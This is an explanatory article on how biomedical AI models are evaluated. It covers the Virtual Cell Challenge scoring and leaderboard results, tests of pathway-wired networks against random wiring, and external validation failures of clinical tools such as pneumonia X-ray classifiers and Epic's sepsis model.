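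### The 2025 Virtual Cell Challenge

Comparisons between models are hard to trust when developers choose their own datasets and metrics, so the Arc Institute set up a public competition. It reduced the activity of 300 genes in a line of human embryonic stem cells, released some of the results for training and kept the rest hidden for teams to predict. More than 1,200 teams submitted predictions.

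Arc Institute's *Virtual Cell Challenge 2025 Wrap-Up* describes three measures for scoring predictions. The first checked whether each prediction was closer to the true profile for its own gene change than to the profiles for the others. The second checked whether the model had listed the right genes as changed. The third was mean absolute error, the average size of the miss across all genes. Almost every model had a worse mean absolute error than the baseline. The rules didn't penalise that, so the leading teams stopped trying to reduce this error and concentrated on the other two measures.

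A team could still improve its score on the first measure by exaggerating its predictions, because that measure added up absolute differences. Suppose that, for two measured genes, the true changes are 4 and 4 after turning down gene A, and 1 and 0 after turning down gene B. A model predicts 1 and 1 for A, which is the right pattern but too small. Its distance from A's true profile is 3 + 3 = 6 and from B's is 0 + 1 = 1, so it counts as a prediction of B. If the team multiplies the prediction by ten, the distances become 12 and 19, and the match is correct even though the prediction is now off by 6 per gene instead of 3.

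gmdbioinformatics (2025) reported in *Arc Virtual Cell Challenge part 2* that some contestants had multiplied their scores with transformations that increased the variance of the data, and that random data treated this way sometimes beat the top models. The files also leaked information about the hidden results, because the organisers supplied the number of cells and the typical amount of RNA for each hidden gene change. The contestant claudiachu99 showed in *Virtual Cell Challenge Shenanigans* that these figures tracked how many genes had changed in activity, since a damaging change leaves fewer healthy cells.

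The winning team, from BioMap Research, combined a pretrained network with plain statistics, such as how often each gene had changed in the training data. The team told the organisers that AI alone did not consistently beat statistical baselines on two of the three measures. Turbine's *How did we get a regression model to the top* describes how the company also did well with regression, a much simpler method. A separate prize for the best average rank on seven measures went to Altos Labs, which had pretrained its neural network on about 7 million cells. This is a better result for deep learning, because a larger set of measures is harder to exploit. Overall, the Arc Institute concluded that models did not yet consistently beat naive baselines on all measures.

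### The 2026 round

For 2026 the organisers made the task harder and closer to what a drug company might want. According to Arc Institute's *The 2026 Virtual Cell Challenge* (2026), teams had to predict the effects of turning down genes in six cell lines for which they received data only on undisturbed cells. The public leaderboard used three of the lines and the final ranking used the other three. Teams could train on any other data they could find.

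The scoring tool, *cell_eval2*, averages six scores, which measure whether predictions are distinguishable, how large the errors are, whether the directions of change are right, how far down the list they stay right, whether the model lists the right genes, and how accurate the predicted sizes are. On each, predicting the average response scores 0 and repeating the real experiment scores 1. The distinguishability measure now uses the angle between profiles, so multiplying a prediction by ten no longer raises the score.

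Illumina, a maker of DNA sequencing machines, won the Challenge with a score of 0.4399, according to DeepTech深科技's *Arc虚拟细胞大赛出结果了，前七名都用真实实验找答案* (2026). FlowState, a team of two independent researchers, scored 0.3348, and Xaira Therapeutics, an AI drug company, scored 0.3263. So as of December 2026, Illumina has the best result for unfamiliar cell types on the Challenge's six-measure average. Its score is a little under halfway between the average response and a repeat of the experiment. The median score on the public leaderboard was 0.071.

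At least the top five teams started with measurements of how other cells responded when the same gene was turned down, then adjusted them for the new cell line. They could do this because existing data from two other cell lines covered 298 of the 300 genes. Xaira combined measured responses with the output of a foundation model trained on more than 37 million cells. FlowState used no pretrained model and spent much of its effort making 222 datasets from 128 studies comparable.

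Illumina (2026) attributes its win to its Billion Cell Atlas, a collection of gene-change experiments in more than 200 disease-related cell lines. Some of those lines may resemble the test lines more closely than any the other teams had, which would explain part of the lead.

In *Human-Steered Recursive Improvement in a Month-Long Virtual Cell Research Campaign*, Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) describe an entry that AI agents built over a month. The team steered the agents with a few messages a day and spent about $7,703. Averaging the responses seen in related cell lines scored 0.1081 on the public leaderboard, already above the median. Weighting each line by its similarity to the target and enlarging the effects raised this to 0.1323. The biggest gain came after the human researcher noticed that every entry had scored zero on one measure, because the scoring gave no credit until the error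 fell below a threshold. The agents then worked on the size of each response separately from its direction, and the score rose to 0.1787. The final entry scored 0.2199 on the hidden lines and came 102nd of 807.

The Arc Institute's analysis, as DeepTech深科技 reports it, found that leading models predicted much the same response to a gene change in every cell line. The predicted responses had a similarity of 0.77 to 0.89 across lines, compared with only 0.55 for the real ones. Some of the gap may come from measurement noise, which makes real responses look less alike than they are. But David Burke, an adviser to the institute, said that current models add little to what a real measurement from another cell line provides. The models also predicted too many effects. A real gene change typically altered 22 to 44 genes significantly, or 102 in the brain tumour line U-87MG, where scores were lower.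 Illumina's predictions typically included about 500.

A model can copy a response from one cell line to another without representing the pathway. It would need to represent the pathway to predict how responses differ between cell types, which is where the models are weakest.

### What a good score would mean for a drug

Reliable predictions would help drug developers because some cells that matter in disease, such as rare types or cells that won't multiply outside the body, are hard to experiment on, and no laboratory could test all 200 million pairs of human genes. Turbine considers predicting responses in new cell types a more realistic test than predicting responses to changes in new genes, because a company choosing a target usually has some data on the gene but little on how it behaves in the diseased tissue.

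Even a perfect score would mean only that software could replace Perturb-seq, which measures RNA. In *A recap of virtual cell releases circa June 2025*, ekernf01 (2025) points out that most layers of gene regulation don't appear in such data. In lung scarring, for example, the TGF-β signal can pass through SMAD2 and SMAD3 without changing how much RNA the cell makes for those proteins, so Perturb-seq would detect the signal only when the two proteins turned other genes on.

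CRISPRi reduces how much of a protein the cell makes, whereas a pill usually blocks one of the protein's activities, often only partly, and may affect other proteins. The pill also has to reach the right tissue at a tolerable dose, and the patient's disease may have been developing for years.

Verge's ALS drug, VRG50635, protected motor neurons in a dish, but its trial found no evidence that it protected them in patients. Even a model that perfectly predicted the dish experiments would therefore have led researchers to choose this drug.

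Poor scores on these tests don't show that an AI-derived drug has the wrong target. PandaOmics, for example, picked TNIK without having to predict how a cell would respond to losing it. But the scores are a reason to doubt any company's claim that its model chose a target by simulating the cell, unless the company can show that the model predicts the response more accurately than both the average response and the measurements already available from other cells.

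## Experiments on building known pathways into a model

Neural networks have mostly failed to learn pathways from data, so some researchers build the pathways in before training. They take them from public databases such as Reactome, KEGG and the Gene Ontology, which record which genes take part in which biological processes. Networks built this way have predicted better than ordinary ones in several studies. But when researchers replaced the true pathways with random groups of genes, most of the networks they tested predicted just as well.

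### How a database becomes a network

A neural network consists of layers of units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds them up and passes the total through a nonlinear function to the next layer. In a fully connected network, every unit takes input from every unit in the layer before. *Strategies to include prior knowledge in omics analysis with deep neural networks*, a review, describes an alternative wired according to known pathways. The first hidden layer (hidden layers sit between input and output) represents genes, the next represents narrow pathways, and later ones represent the broader processes those pathways belong to. Training adjusts only the weights of connections listed in the pathway database, and the rest stay at zero.

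Suppose a database lists genes A, B and C in pathway 1 and genes C, D and E in pathway 2, and doesn't mention gene F. The developer turns this into a grid of ones and zeros, known as a mask:

| Gene | Pathway 1 | Pathway 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 0 |
| C | 1 | 1 |
| D | 0 | 1 |
| E | 0 | 1 |
| F | 0 | 0 |

activity of a pathway unit = f(sum over all genes of mask × weight × gene measurement, plus a constant)

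Here f is the curve. A fully connected network would have 12 weights between the genes and the pathway units, and this one has six. The reduction is greater in larger networks. With 20,000 genes and 1,000 pathways of 50 genes each, the mask cuts 20 million weights to 50,000. But the mask also prevents gene F from ever affecting the prediction, however much it matters in the disease.

### DCell and P-NET

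DCell (2018) is an early and influential example. It predicts how fast a yeast cell grows after researchers delete some of its genes, and its layers follow the Gene Ontology's hierarchy of cell parts and processes. The Ideker Lab developed it and trained it on about 12 million measurements, most of them from yeast with two genes deleted, and reports that it predicted growth more accurately than earlier methods. The lab calls the network "visible" because a user can look up the state of each subsystem inside it. *Using deep learning to model the hierarchical structure and function* (2018) reports that 484 subsystems, 21% of the total, accounted for 80% of the importance for predicting growth. DCell's data came from deliberate gene deletions on a scale medicine doesn't have, so its results are weak evidence about small datasets.

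P-NET is closer to the medical problem. Elmarakeby, Hwang and colleagues (*Biologically informed deep neural network for prostate cancer discovery*, 2021) trained it to tell 680 primary prostate tumours from 333 that had become resistant to hormone-lowering treatment. The inputs were mutations and extra or missing copies of genes, and the hidden layers were based on 3,007 Reactome pathways. The network had about 71,000 weights, while a fully connected network with the same units would have more than 270 million. P-NET still had about 70 weights per tumour, whereas the sample-size formula for ordinary regression required about 85 patients per weight.

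P-NET reached an AUC of 0.93 and beat logistic regression, decision trees and other standard methods. At every training size the team tried, from 100 to 811 tumours, it also had a higher average AUC than a fully connected network with the same number of weights, but the difference was statistically significant only up to 500 tumours.

Elmarakeby and colleagues claimed "complete model interpretability". They scored each gene and pathway by how much it shifted the prediction. The top genes included several known to drive prostate cancer, such as AR and TP53, and a less expected one, MDM4, which restrains the tumour-suppressing protein that TP53 encodes. Disabling MDM4 in four prostate cancer cell lines reduced the cells' viability by about 50–80%.

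The experiment is good evidence that these cells depend on MDM4, but it doesn't show that P-NET was needed to find the gene. Extra copies of MDM4 were much more common in the resistant tumours, with a chi-squared statistic of 40.8 (p ≈ 2 × 10⁻¹⁰), so MDM4 would have passed the strict cut-off for testing 20,000 genes one at a time. Many other genes might have passed too, and P-NET may have helped to choose among them.

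### Replacing the pathways with random ones

Unlike in a fully connected network, each unit in P-NET has few connections, and those connections follow known biology. Having few connections, called sparsity, reduces overfitting whether or not the biology is right. To separate the effects of sparsity and biology, researchers can keep the number of connections the same and randomize which genes connect to which units.

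Few developers have based their case mainly on this comparison. Selby, Jakhmola and colleagues (2025), in *Visible neural networks for multi-omics integration*, reviewed 86 papers on pathway-wired networks and found that 54 compared their model with a neural network that had no biology built in. Such a comparison isolates the effect of the biology only if the other network is equally sparse.

The largest test of random wiring is by Caranzano, Pancotti and colleagues (2025), in *Sparsity is All You Need*. They took 15 published models, each with the data and prediction task of its original study, and trained a true and a randomly wired version of each. The random version kept the same number of connections per unit. They repeated every comparison 20 times, each time splitting the patients or samples afresh into 80% for training and 20% for testing. In 12 models the two versions did not differ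 significantly, and in the other three the random version was better. These are some of the average scores:

| Model | Task | Measure | True pathways | Random wiring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P-NET | Prostate cancer type | AUC | 0.899 | 0.887–0.896 |
| PINNet | Alzheimer's disease | AUC | 0.974 | 0.974 |
| PASNet | Long or short cancer survival | AUC | 0.600 | 0.608 |
| DeepKEGG | Cancer recurrence | AUC | 0.892 | 0.897 |
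| pathDNN | Drug sensitivity | R² | 0.801 | 0.806 |
| MPVNN | Cancer survival | C-index | 0.632 | 0.645 |

(The C-index is the share of pairs of patients whom the model puts in the right order of survival.) Random wiring scored higher than true wiring in three models, DeepKEGG, pathDNN and MPVNN. The margins are tiny, and the 20 runs reuse the same patients, which makes small differences look more significant than they are, so there is little reason to think random wiring is better. But true wiring gave no measurable advantage in any of the 15 models. One of them, PINNet, had outperformed models with no biology built in, according to Selby and colleagues, so its advantage over them must have come from something other than the pathways.

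Thirty different random wirings of five of the models gave much the same scores, so luck in the random wiring doesn't explain the result. Caranzano and colleagues also varied the share of missing connections from 60% to 99%. The share set by the databases was never better than the best arbitrary share, and in two of five models it was significantly worse. This comparison slightly favors the arbitrary shares, because the team chose the best one using the test results.

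An earlier study, *Large sample size and nonlinear sparse models outline epistatic effects* (Verplaetse, Passemiers and colleagues, 2023), reached the same conclusion using the protein-coding DNA of 3,318 people with inflammatory bowel disease and 480 without it. A network wired to match KEGG pathways had an AUC of 0.758, and one with the same number of random connections had 0.759. A fully connected network, with 6.5 million weights instead of about 25,500, scored 0.743. The best result, 0.776, came from averaging 100 randomly wired networks.

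### The P-NET result that points the other way

In *Reusability report*, Pedersen, Tesileanu and colleagues (2023) also rewired P-NET at random, training 30 copies with the true connections and 30 with shuffled ones. The shuffled copies performed significantly worse, and the team concluded that the Reactome pathways are important to P-NET's accuracy. Caranzano and colleagues found no significant difference for the same model.

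The two teams measured different sources of random variation. Pedersen and colleagues gave each copy different starting weights but tested all 30 on the same 102 tumours, so if the true wiring happened to suit those tumours, every copy would benefit. Caranzano and colleagues changed the test patients in every run, which is closer to what a hospital would want to know. The shuffling may also have differed. Pedersen and colleagues describe keeping the total number of connections, whereas Caranzano and colleagues kept the number of connections for each unit. A few pathways have far more genes than the rest, and a shuffle that evens out these differences changes the network's shape as well as its biology. Caranzano and colleagues' later result is therefore more convincing, but P-NET remains the best candidate for a real, small benefit.

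### What a tie with random wiring means

It seems odd that a random group of genes could do the work of a real pathway. The reason is probably that many genes carry traces of the same few hidden factors, as Bratsberg and colleagues proposed for disease data in general. Suppose the outcome depends on how fast a tumour's cells divide, and that each gene has a correlation of only 0.3 with that speed but otherwise varies independently. The correlation between the speed and the average of any 50 genes is then:

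0.3 ÷ √(0.09 + 0.91/50) = 0.91

A unit that averages 50 random genes would therefore track the speed almost as well as one that averages 50 genes from the cell-division pathway. If the disease worked like this, the choice of genes would hardly affect the score.

If a network predicts just as well when its pathway units receive unrelated genes, a good score is no evidence for the pathway names attached to those units. The accuracy of a unit labelled "cell cycle", for example, can't show that the cell cycle drives the disease. Such a tie doesn't prove that the pathway database is wrong. It also doesn't prove that sparse wiring is useless, since the sparse networks beat the fully connected one in the bowel disease study.

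The explanations for individual genes are more reliable, but they don't depend on the pathways built into the model either. Caranzano and colleagues compared DeepKEGG's 100 most important features with a list of genes linked to tumours. The version with true pathways had 21 matches, and the version with random pathways had 20.

### Gaps and errors in the databases

Defenders of pathway wiring can argue that the fault lies with the databases, which have large gaps, rather than with the idea. In the bowel disease study, 15,219 of the 23,177 genes belonged to no KEGG pathway. Verplaetse and colleagues connected all of these to a single dummy unit, so the "true" network had real pathway information for only a third of its genes. They also kept only one pathway per gene, chosen at random from those KEGG listed, but a version with every listed connection did no better (0.756). Reactome and KEGG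 also describe pathways as fixed, while Caranzano and colleagues point out that real ones change with cell state and disease.

False connections may do less harm than missing ones. *Biologically informed neural network models are robust to spurious interactions via self-pruning* (Nordenstorm, Baghdassarian and colleagues, 2026) reports that training tends to remove connections that shouldn't be there. This makes sense because a network can shrink the weight of a listed connection towards zero but can't restore a connection that the mask has deleted.

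Better databases might therefore help, but these experiments can't show how much. Biological knowledge does improve some models when it is added in another form. *VANDAM* (2026) describes a model that takes DNA sequences as input and learns, as a side task, to predict biological properties of each region. Replacing the real properties with shuffled or artificial ones in pretraining lowered the average AUC over eight tasks by 0.034 to 0.047. In later training on several tasks at once, the same replacement lowered AUC by only 0.011 to 0.016. The knowledge here gave the model extra examples to learn from, whereas a mask only restricts what a model can learn.

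### Whether the smallest datasets benefit most

P-NET's advantage was clearest with 500 tumours or fewer, where built-in knowledge ought to matter most. But it was compared with a fully connected network, so sparsity alone could explain the advantage.

Verplaetse and colleagues also trained their models on subsets of their data. An additive model, which sums the effects of single variants, did best with few people, and the KEGG-wired network overtook it only at about 3,000. A researcher with 200 patients might therefore do better with an additive model than with any network. The team didn't include random wiring in this part of the study, and Caranzano and colleagues didn't shrink their training sets step by step. True pathways might still beat random ones with only 100 or 200 patients, but the evidence is missing.

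### Whether the explanations stay the same

A network wired according to known pathways could still be useful if it reliably identified the right biology. At a minimum, retraining it on the same patients should give the same explanation. Esser-Skala and Fortelny (2023), in *Reliable interpretability of biology-inspired deep neural networks*, found that only one of 25 published models had been tested for this.

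When P-NET was retrained 50 times with different random starting weights, its accuracy hardly changed. Many importance scores also stayed similar, but a significant number did not. In two layers, the pathway that ranked first in the published network ranked second in the retrained ones. Importance scores varied much more in DTox, a network that predicts whether chemicals are toxic. The correlation between the scores from two runs ranged from 0.98 to −0.98, so the ranking from one run could be almost the reverse of the ranking from another.

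Their next experiment showed that a stable explanation can also be wrong. They shuffled the labels so that the tumours marked as resistant were a random selection. P-NET then had no real pattern to learn, and its AUC fell to about 0.5. The importance scores were still consistent from one retraining to the next, and they correlated at 0.48 with the scores from the real data. The network's wiring was producing them, because a unit with many inputs receives more information and tends to score higher whatever the data contain.

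Esser-Skala and Fortelny corrected for the effect of the network's wiring by subtracting the shuffled-label scores from the real ones. AR and MDM4 remained important, but TP53 dropped below the level that the wiring alone would produce, which suggests that P-NET had ranked it highly partly because so many pathways include it. The correction also made the explanations more specific to each cancer. When they trained P-NET separately on lung, breast, bowel and prostate cancers, the raw scores for different cancers had correlations of 0.55 to 0.83. After the correction, these fell to between −0.02 and 0.47.

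Developers have also tried to make explanations more stable during training, mainly with dropout, which switches off random units at each step so that the network can't rely on any one of them. Avelar, Ou-Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Biologically Informed Deep Neural Networks for Multi-Omic Integration*, trained 2,560 networks wired to follow known pathways on breast cancer data, with dropout rates from 0% to 90%. More dropout made the pathway scores agree better between runs, with a sharp jump between 70% and 80%. Beyond that point the networks predicted cancer subtype and survival less well, and the scores for different pathways became more alike, so the extra agreement came partly from the networks learning less about each pathway.

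### Models built on equations

A mask records only which genes belong together. A mechanistic model goes further and describes with equations how the amount of each molecule changes over time. If protein B switches on the production of scar protein C, a simple version is:

rate of change of C = k × B ÷ (K + B) − d × C

Here k is the maximum rate of production, K is the amount of B that gives half that rate, and d is the rate at which C breaks down. With k = 10, K = 2 and d = 0.5, C settles at 10 when B is 2. A drug that halves B lowers C by a third, to 6.7. But if a patient starts with a B level of 20, halving it lowers C by only 8%, because production was already close to its maximum. Unlike a pathway mask, this model has just three numbers to estimate and can predict the effect of a dose that nobody has tried.

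This approach depends on someone choosing the right equation. If C also acts back on B, as IL-11 acts back on its source in lung scarring, the predictions above are wrong. Hybrid models are meant to reduce this risk by using a neural network to learn what the equations leave out.

*Leveraging Biokinetic Knowledge Priors for Data-Scarce Bioprocess Modeling* (2026) compares nine methods for a related problem, modeling processes driven by living cells from scarce data. Fitted equations alone had an average R² of 0.20, barely better than the 0.16 from predicting the mean. A neural network for sequences, without the equations, reached 0.49. Two hybrids that built the structure of the equations into the network did best, at 0.52 and 0.55. But a hybrid that used fixed equations with only a weak neural correction scored 0.09, worse than predicting the mean. Built-in equations can therefore help when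 data are scarce, but most of the accuracy came from the flexible part of the model, and a rigid version of the same knowledge made predictions worse.

These methods need measurements of the same system over time. *Position* (2025), which calls for more work of this kind, says most biology-informed machine learning still uses static molecular data and lists pharmacology among the few exceptions. Pharmacologists can get such measurements by taking repeated blood samples after a dose.

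## Clinical prediction tools tested outside the place they were built

A clinical AI tool can be useful without representing a biological pathway. If a hospital wants to know which patients are about to become seriously ill, a model that predicts this from indirect signs is good enough, as long as those signs are linked to illness in the same way in other patients. External validation tests whether they are, and the model's performance generally drops.

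### A pneumonia model that recognised the hospital

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained a neural network to find pneumonia on chest X-rays. Their 158,323 images came from a group of hospitals in Indiana, Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the NIH's own hospital. They trained the model on NIH and Mount Sinai images, held back a fifth of those patients for testing, and kept all the Indiana images for external validation. The AUC was 0.931 on the held-back patients and 0.815 in Indiana.

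At Mount Sinai, one of the two training hospitals, 34.2% of the images counted as pneumonia, compared with 1.2% at the other, the NIH. Using only the hospital to rank the images, with every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image, gives an AUC of 0.861. This works because about nine in ten of the pneumonia cases came from Mount Sinai and about eight in ten of the other images came from the NIH, so a random pneumonia image usually ranks above a random image without pneumonia.

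Zech and colleagues trained a neural network to tell which of the two hospitals an image came from, and it was right for more than 99.9% of the images from each. One clue was a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image to mark left or right, but most parts of an image were enough on their own. Machine-learning researchers call a clue like this a shortcut, because it predicts the answer in the training data but has nothing to do with the disease.

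To check whether the pneumonia network relied on the hospital, the team built five training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. The overall pneumonia rate was always 5%, but its split between the hospitals varied:

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at the NIH | AUC on held-back patients | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
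| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

The more strongly an image's hospital predicted pneumonia, the higher the model's internal score and the lower its score in Indiana. When the hospitals had equal pneumonia rates, the model had no such shortcut to learn, and the two scores were almost the same. The Indiana scores are imprecise because only 39 of the images there showed pneumonia, which gives each AUC a margin of error of about 0.09. Some of the difference between the hospitals also came from labelling, because the software that read Mount Sinai's reports counted pneumonia whenever a radiologist raised it as a possibility.

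External validation doesn't catch every shortcut. Doctors treat a collapsed lung by putting a tube in the chest, so many X-rays of collapsed lungs show the tube. Zech and colleagues point out that a network trained to spot collapsed lungs could learn to spot tubes instead. It would do well at any hospital, but it could miss the patients in an emergency department who still need a tube.

### When the test data leak into training

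Data leakage can make a model's scores wrong before the model leaves the laboratory. *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2023) collected 22 papers from 17 fields that had reported errors in their own fields' use of machine learning. All 22 described data leakage, and together they identified 294 affected studies. Princeton University's running version of the list, *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, had reached 648 studies in 30 fields by May 2024.

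The most familiar mistake is to test a model on data used to build it. A subtler mistake is to give the model information it wouldn't have in real use. One study predicted high blood pressure from variables that included whether the patient took blood pressure drugs. The test patients can also be too easy to diagnose. A study of autism left out the borderline cases, which are the hardest.

Choosing variables before splitting the data is especially damaging when patients are few. Suppose that in the lung study, with its 100 patients and 20,000 genes, no gene is related to how fast the disease progresses. A researcher picks the 20 genes that best separate fast from slow progression in all 100 patients, then trains a model on 80 of the patients and tests it on the other 20. By luck, each chosen gene has a correlation of about 0.35 with the outcome. The correlation also holds in the test patients,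 because their data helped to choose the genes. If the genes vary independently, a model that adds up the 20 genes will have an AUC of about 0.99 on the test patients. If she had chosen the genes using only the 80 training patients, the AUC would be about 0.5.

In some fields, most of the papers reviewers checked had leakage, including 39 of 50 in one radiology review and 23 of 41 in a genomics review. These shares don't measure how common leakage is in general, because reviewers may look hardest where they already suspect trouble. But Kapoor and Narayanan regard their total as a lower bound, since most reviewers read only the papers, not the code. Journals with high standards also miss leakage. AI Snake Oil's *Introducing the REFORMS checklist for ML-based science* describes a 2020 cancer paper in *Nature* that was cited more than 600 times before anyone found the leak.

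Models for covid-19 combined several of these faults. In 2021 Roberts and colleagues reviewed 62 papers on diagnosing the disease from scans and X-rays. The Princeton list records leakage in 16 of them, including missing test sets, duplicate images in the training and test data, and unrepresentative test patients. Avoiding these errors would not have been enough to make the models work elsewhere. *Discovery of a Generalization Gap of Convolutional Neural Networks* (Ben Ahmed, Goldgof and colleagues, 2021) found that covid-19 models were accurate on X-rays from sources they had trained on and poor on X-rays from other sources. The networks could pick up differences between X-ray machines or in how patients stood in them. If a developer takes covid-19 images from one hospital and healthy ones from another, a model can classify every image correctly just by identifying the hospital.

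### New patients at the same hospital

A model's score can also drop within the same hospital. Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability*, studied a model that detects covid-19 on chest X-rays. Its AUC was 0.76 on patients from its development dataset, which ran from February 2020 to February 2021, and 0.67 on a second dataset from the same institution, which ran to January 2022.

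Over those two years new variants spread, many people were vaccinated and doctors changed how they treated the disease, so X-rays of infected patients may have looked different. But the two datasets overlap by almost a year, so there are other possible explanations. The first split into training and test patients may also have been lucky, and the researchers redrew it 200 times to check.

Differences between hospitals' patients matter in a similar way. Malcom reports in *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* that a widely used sepsis model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses. That model is the best-known case of a tool that spread before outsiders had tested it.

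### The Epic Sepsis Model in Michigan

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail. Early treatment saves lives, but sepsis is hard to recognise while it is developing. More than half of US hospitals use electronic records from Epic Systems, which released a sepsis prediction model in 2018. The model gives each patient a score from 0 to 100 and updates it every 15 minutes. Hundreds of hospitals adopted the model.

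Researchers at the University of Michigan then tested it on 38,455 admissions to the university's hospital between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis developed in 2,552 of them, or 7%. The hospital's alert went off at a score of 6, which Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* notes was within Epic's recommended range. The model flagged 6,971 admissions (18%) but missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases (67%), so it found 843. The number of flagged patients for each true case was therefore:

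6,971 ÷ 843 = 8.3

Picking 6,971 admissions at random would have found about 463 cases, so the model was only a little better than chance, with an AUC of 0.63.

Doctors had already noticed many of the 843 patients with sepsis whom the model flagged. Only 183 of the 843 had not received antibiotics in time. If the alert is meant to find patients whom doctors would otherwise treat too late, staff had to check about 38 flagged patients to find each one (6,971 ÷ 183). This counts each patient once, but a patient whose score stays high can set off more than one alert.

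Epic had reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* explains that the company identified sepsis from billing codes and treated the moment a doctor intervened as its onset. The Michigan team used criteria closer to those of US health agencies. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but used a different definition of sepsis. Part of the gap between the Michigan team's 0.63 and Epic's figures therefore comes from the change of definition, not from the move to a new hospital.

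### Alerts after the doctor has acted

The definition matters because the model used doctors' own actions, such as ordering antibiotics, to make its predictions. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, measured how much it depended on them. They used 77,582 Michigan admissions, 4.9% of which involved sepsis, and varied the point at which they stopped counting scores:

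| Scores counted | AUC | Sensitivity | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Until the patient went home or died | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Until the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Until staff first ordered a test or treatment for sepsis | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

In the last row, sepsis was as common among flagged patients as among all patients, so an alert gave no information about who had it. In 84.8% of sepsis cases, staff had ordered a test or treatment before the patient met the criteria. For most patients with sepsis, an alert would therefore have been useful only before that order, when the model did no better than guessing.

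Part of the fall from 0.62 to 0.47 may be because stopping earlier leaves less data about each patient, which makes prediction harder for any model. But an AUC of 0.87 that depends on the doctor having already acted is of little use to the doctor. As with the chest tubes, a test at another hospital could have produced the same high score, because doctors everywhere order antibiotics for suspected sepsis.

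### Response to schizophrenia drugs in five trials

In clinical trials, researchers choose patients by written rules and measure them in the same way, so it's reasonable to hope that models would transfer better between trials than between sets of messy hospital records. Chekroud, Hawrilenko and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Illusory generalizability of clinical prediction models*, using five trials of antipsychotic drugs for schizophrenia. All five came from one company, Janssen, compared a drug with placebo and used the same symptom scale. They took place between 2004 and 2009 at 194 sites on four continents.

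The team analysed the 1,513 patients who had a symptom score after four weeks. One trial covered adults in their first episode (321 patients), two covered adults with chronic illness (430 and 481), one covered older adults (99) and one covered teenagers (182). The researchers used 217 variables for each patient, including symptoms, psychiatric history, blood tests and the treatment given, to predict whether the patient would meet standard criteria for remission at four weeks. They used an elastic net, which is similar to the lasso but has a second penalty that spreads weight across correlated variables.

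They scored the models by balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, on which guessing scores 0.5. To test a model within a trial, they divided the trial's patients into ten parts, trained the model on nine and tested it on the tenth, rotating until each part had served as the test. They repeated this with ten different divisions.

| Patients used for the test | Average balanced accuracy | Range | Models better than chance |
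|---|---|---|---|
| The same ones used for training | 0.72 | 0.66–0.77 | 5 of 5 |
| Held-back patients from the same trial | 0.60 | 0.56–0.67 | 3 of 5 |
| Patients from another trial | 0.54 | 0.48–0.61 | 3 of 20 |
| Patients from the fifth trial, after training on the other four | 0.54 | 0.50–0.58 | 2 of 5 |

The accurate results in this study came from testing the models on their own training patients. Performance fell from 0.72 to 0.60 on held-out patients from the same trial. This was ordinary overfitting, and it made up two-thirds of the total drop. Moving to a new trial removed most of the modest skill that remained. People often summarise the study as showing that models were accurate in one trial and useless in the next, which overlooks the first drop.

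The samples may have been too small. By the sample-size formula for ordinary regression, 217 variables would need about 18,000 patients if they explained as little of the outcome as in the earlier example, and the largest trial had 481. The elastic net needs fewer because it drops variables, but PsychiatryOnline's *Many AI-Guided Psychosis Prediction Tools Not Much Better Than Chance* (2024) reports that Chekroud himself thinks models built on small samples have generated more enthusiasm than they deserved. Pooling four trials gave between 1,032 and 1,414 training patients and didn't help. Either this was still far too few, or the variables were of little use for predicting who would recover.

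Chekroud and colleagues offer three possible explanations for the models' poor predictions across trials: the trials may have lacked the right information, such as patients' social circumstances; patients with the same diagnosis may differ too much; or outcomes may depend on how each trial recruited and treated people. Remission rates did vary, at 47% in the first-episode trial and 24% among older adults, but models did little better between the most similar trials. The three pairs that beat chance all involved adult trials, and this pattern didn't hold consistently when the team defined improvement in other ways.

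The study covers one disease whose biology is poorly understood, so it can't show that predicting drug response won't work in other diseases. But its design is strong. The team registered its plan in 2016, before it had the data, and random forests gave the same pattern. Chekroud owns shares in a mental health company and is an inventor on patent applications for treating depression, so he had little reason to want prediction to fail. The result applies directly to a company that trains a model on a small Phase 2 trial to choose patients for Phase 3.

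### The second version of the sepsis model

Epic released a new sepsis model in 2022. It uses gradient-boosted trees, a method that adds up many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the ones before it. Hospitals can retrain the model on their own records. According to Epic, by August 2025, 95 health care organisations with 731 hospitals were using it, and more than 100 organisations still used the original.

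Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the new version on 227,091 hospital visits in four US health systems, each of which had retrained it. To compare them, the researchers set the alert at each site so that it caught 60% of the sepsis cases:

| Health system | AUC | Score that triggers an alert | Flagged patients per true case | Sepsis cases left out |
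|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 7.7 | 30% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 3.8 | 15% |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 37 | 4.0 | 10% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 5.0 | 20% |

On the same visits, the original model had AUCs of 0.65 to 0.84, and the new one beat it at every site. The new model's AUCs were still 0.80 to 0.90 when the researchers counted only scores from before doctors had ordered antibiotics, cultures or a lactate test. So Epic seems to have fixed much of the original model's worst fault.

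Epic advises hospitals to ignore scores from the first hour until the patient has a blood count, so the researchers left out patients who developed sepsis before then. If those patients count as missed, the Michigan alert caught about 42% of cases rather than 60%.

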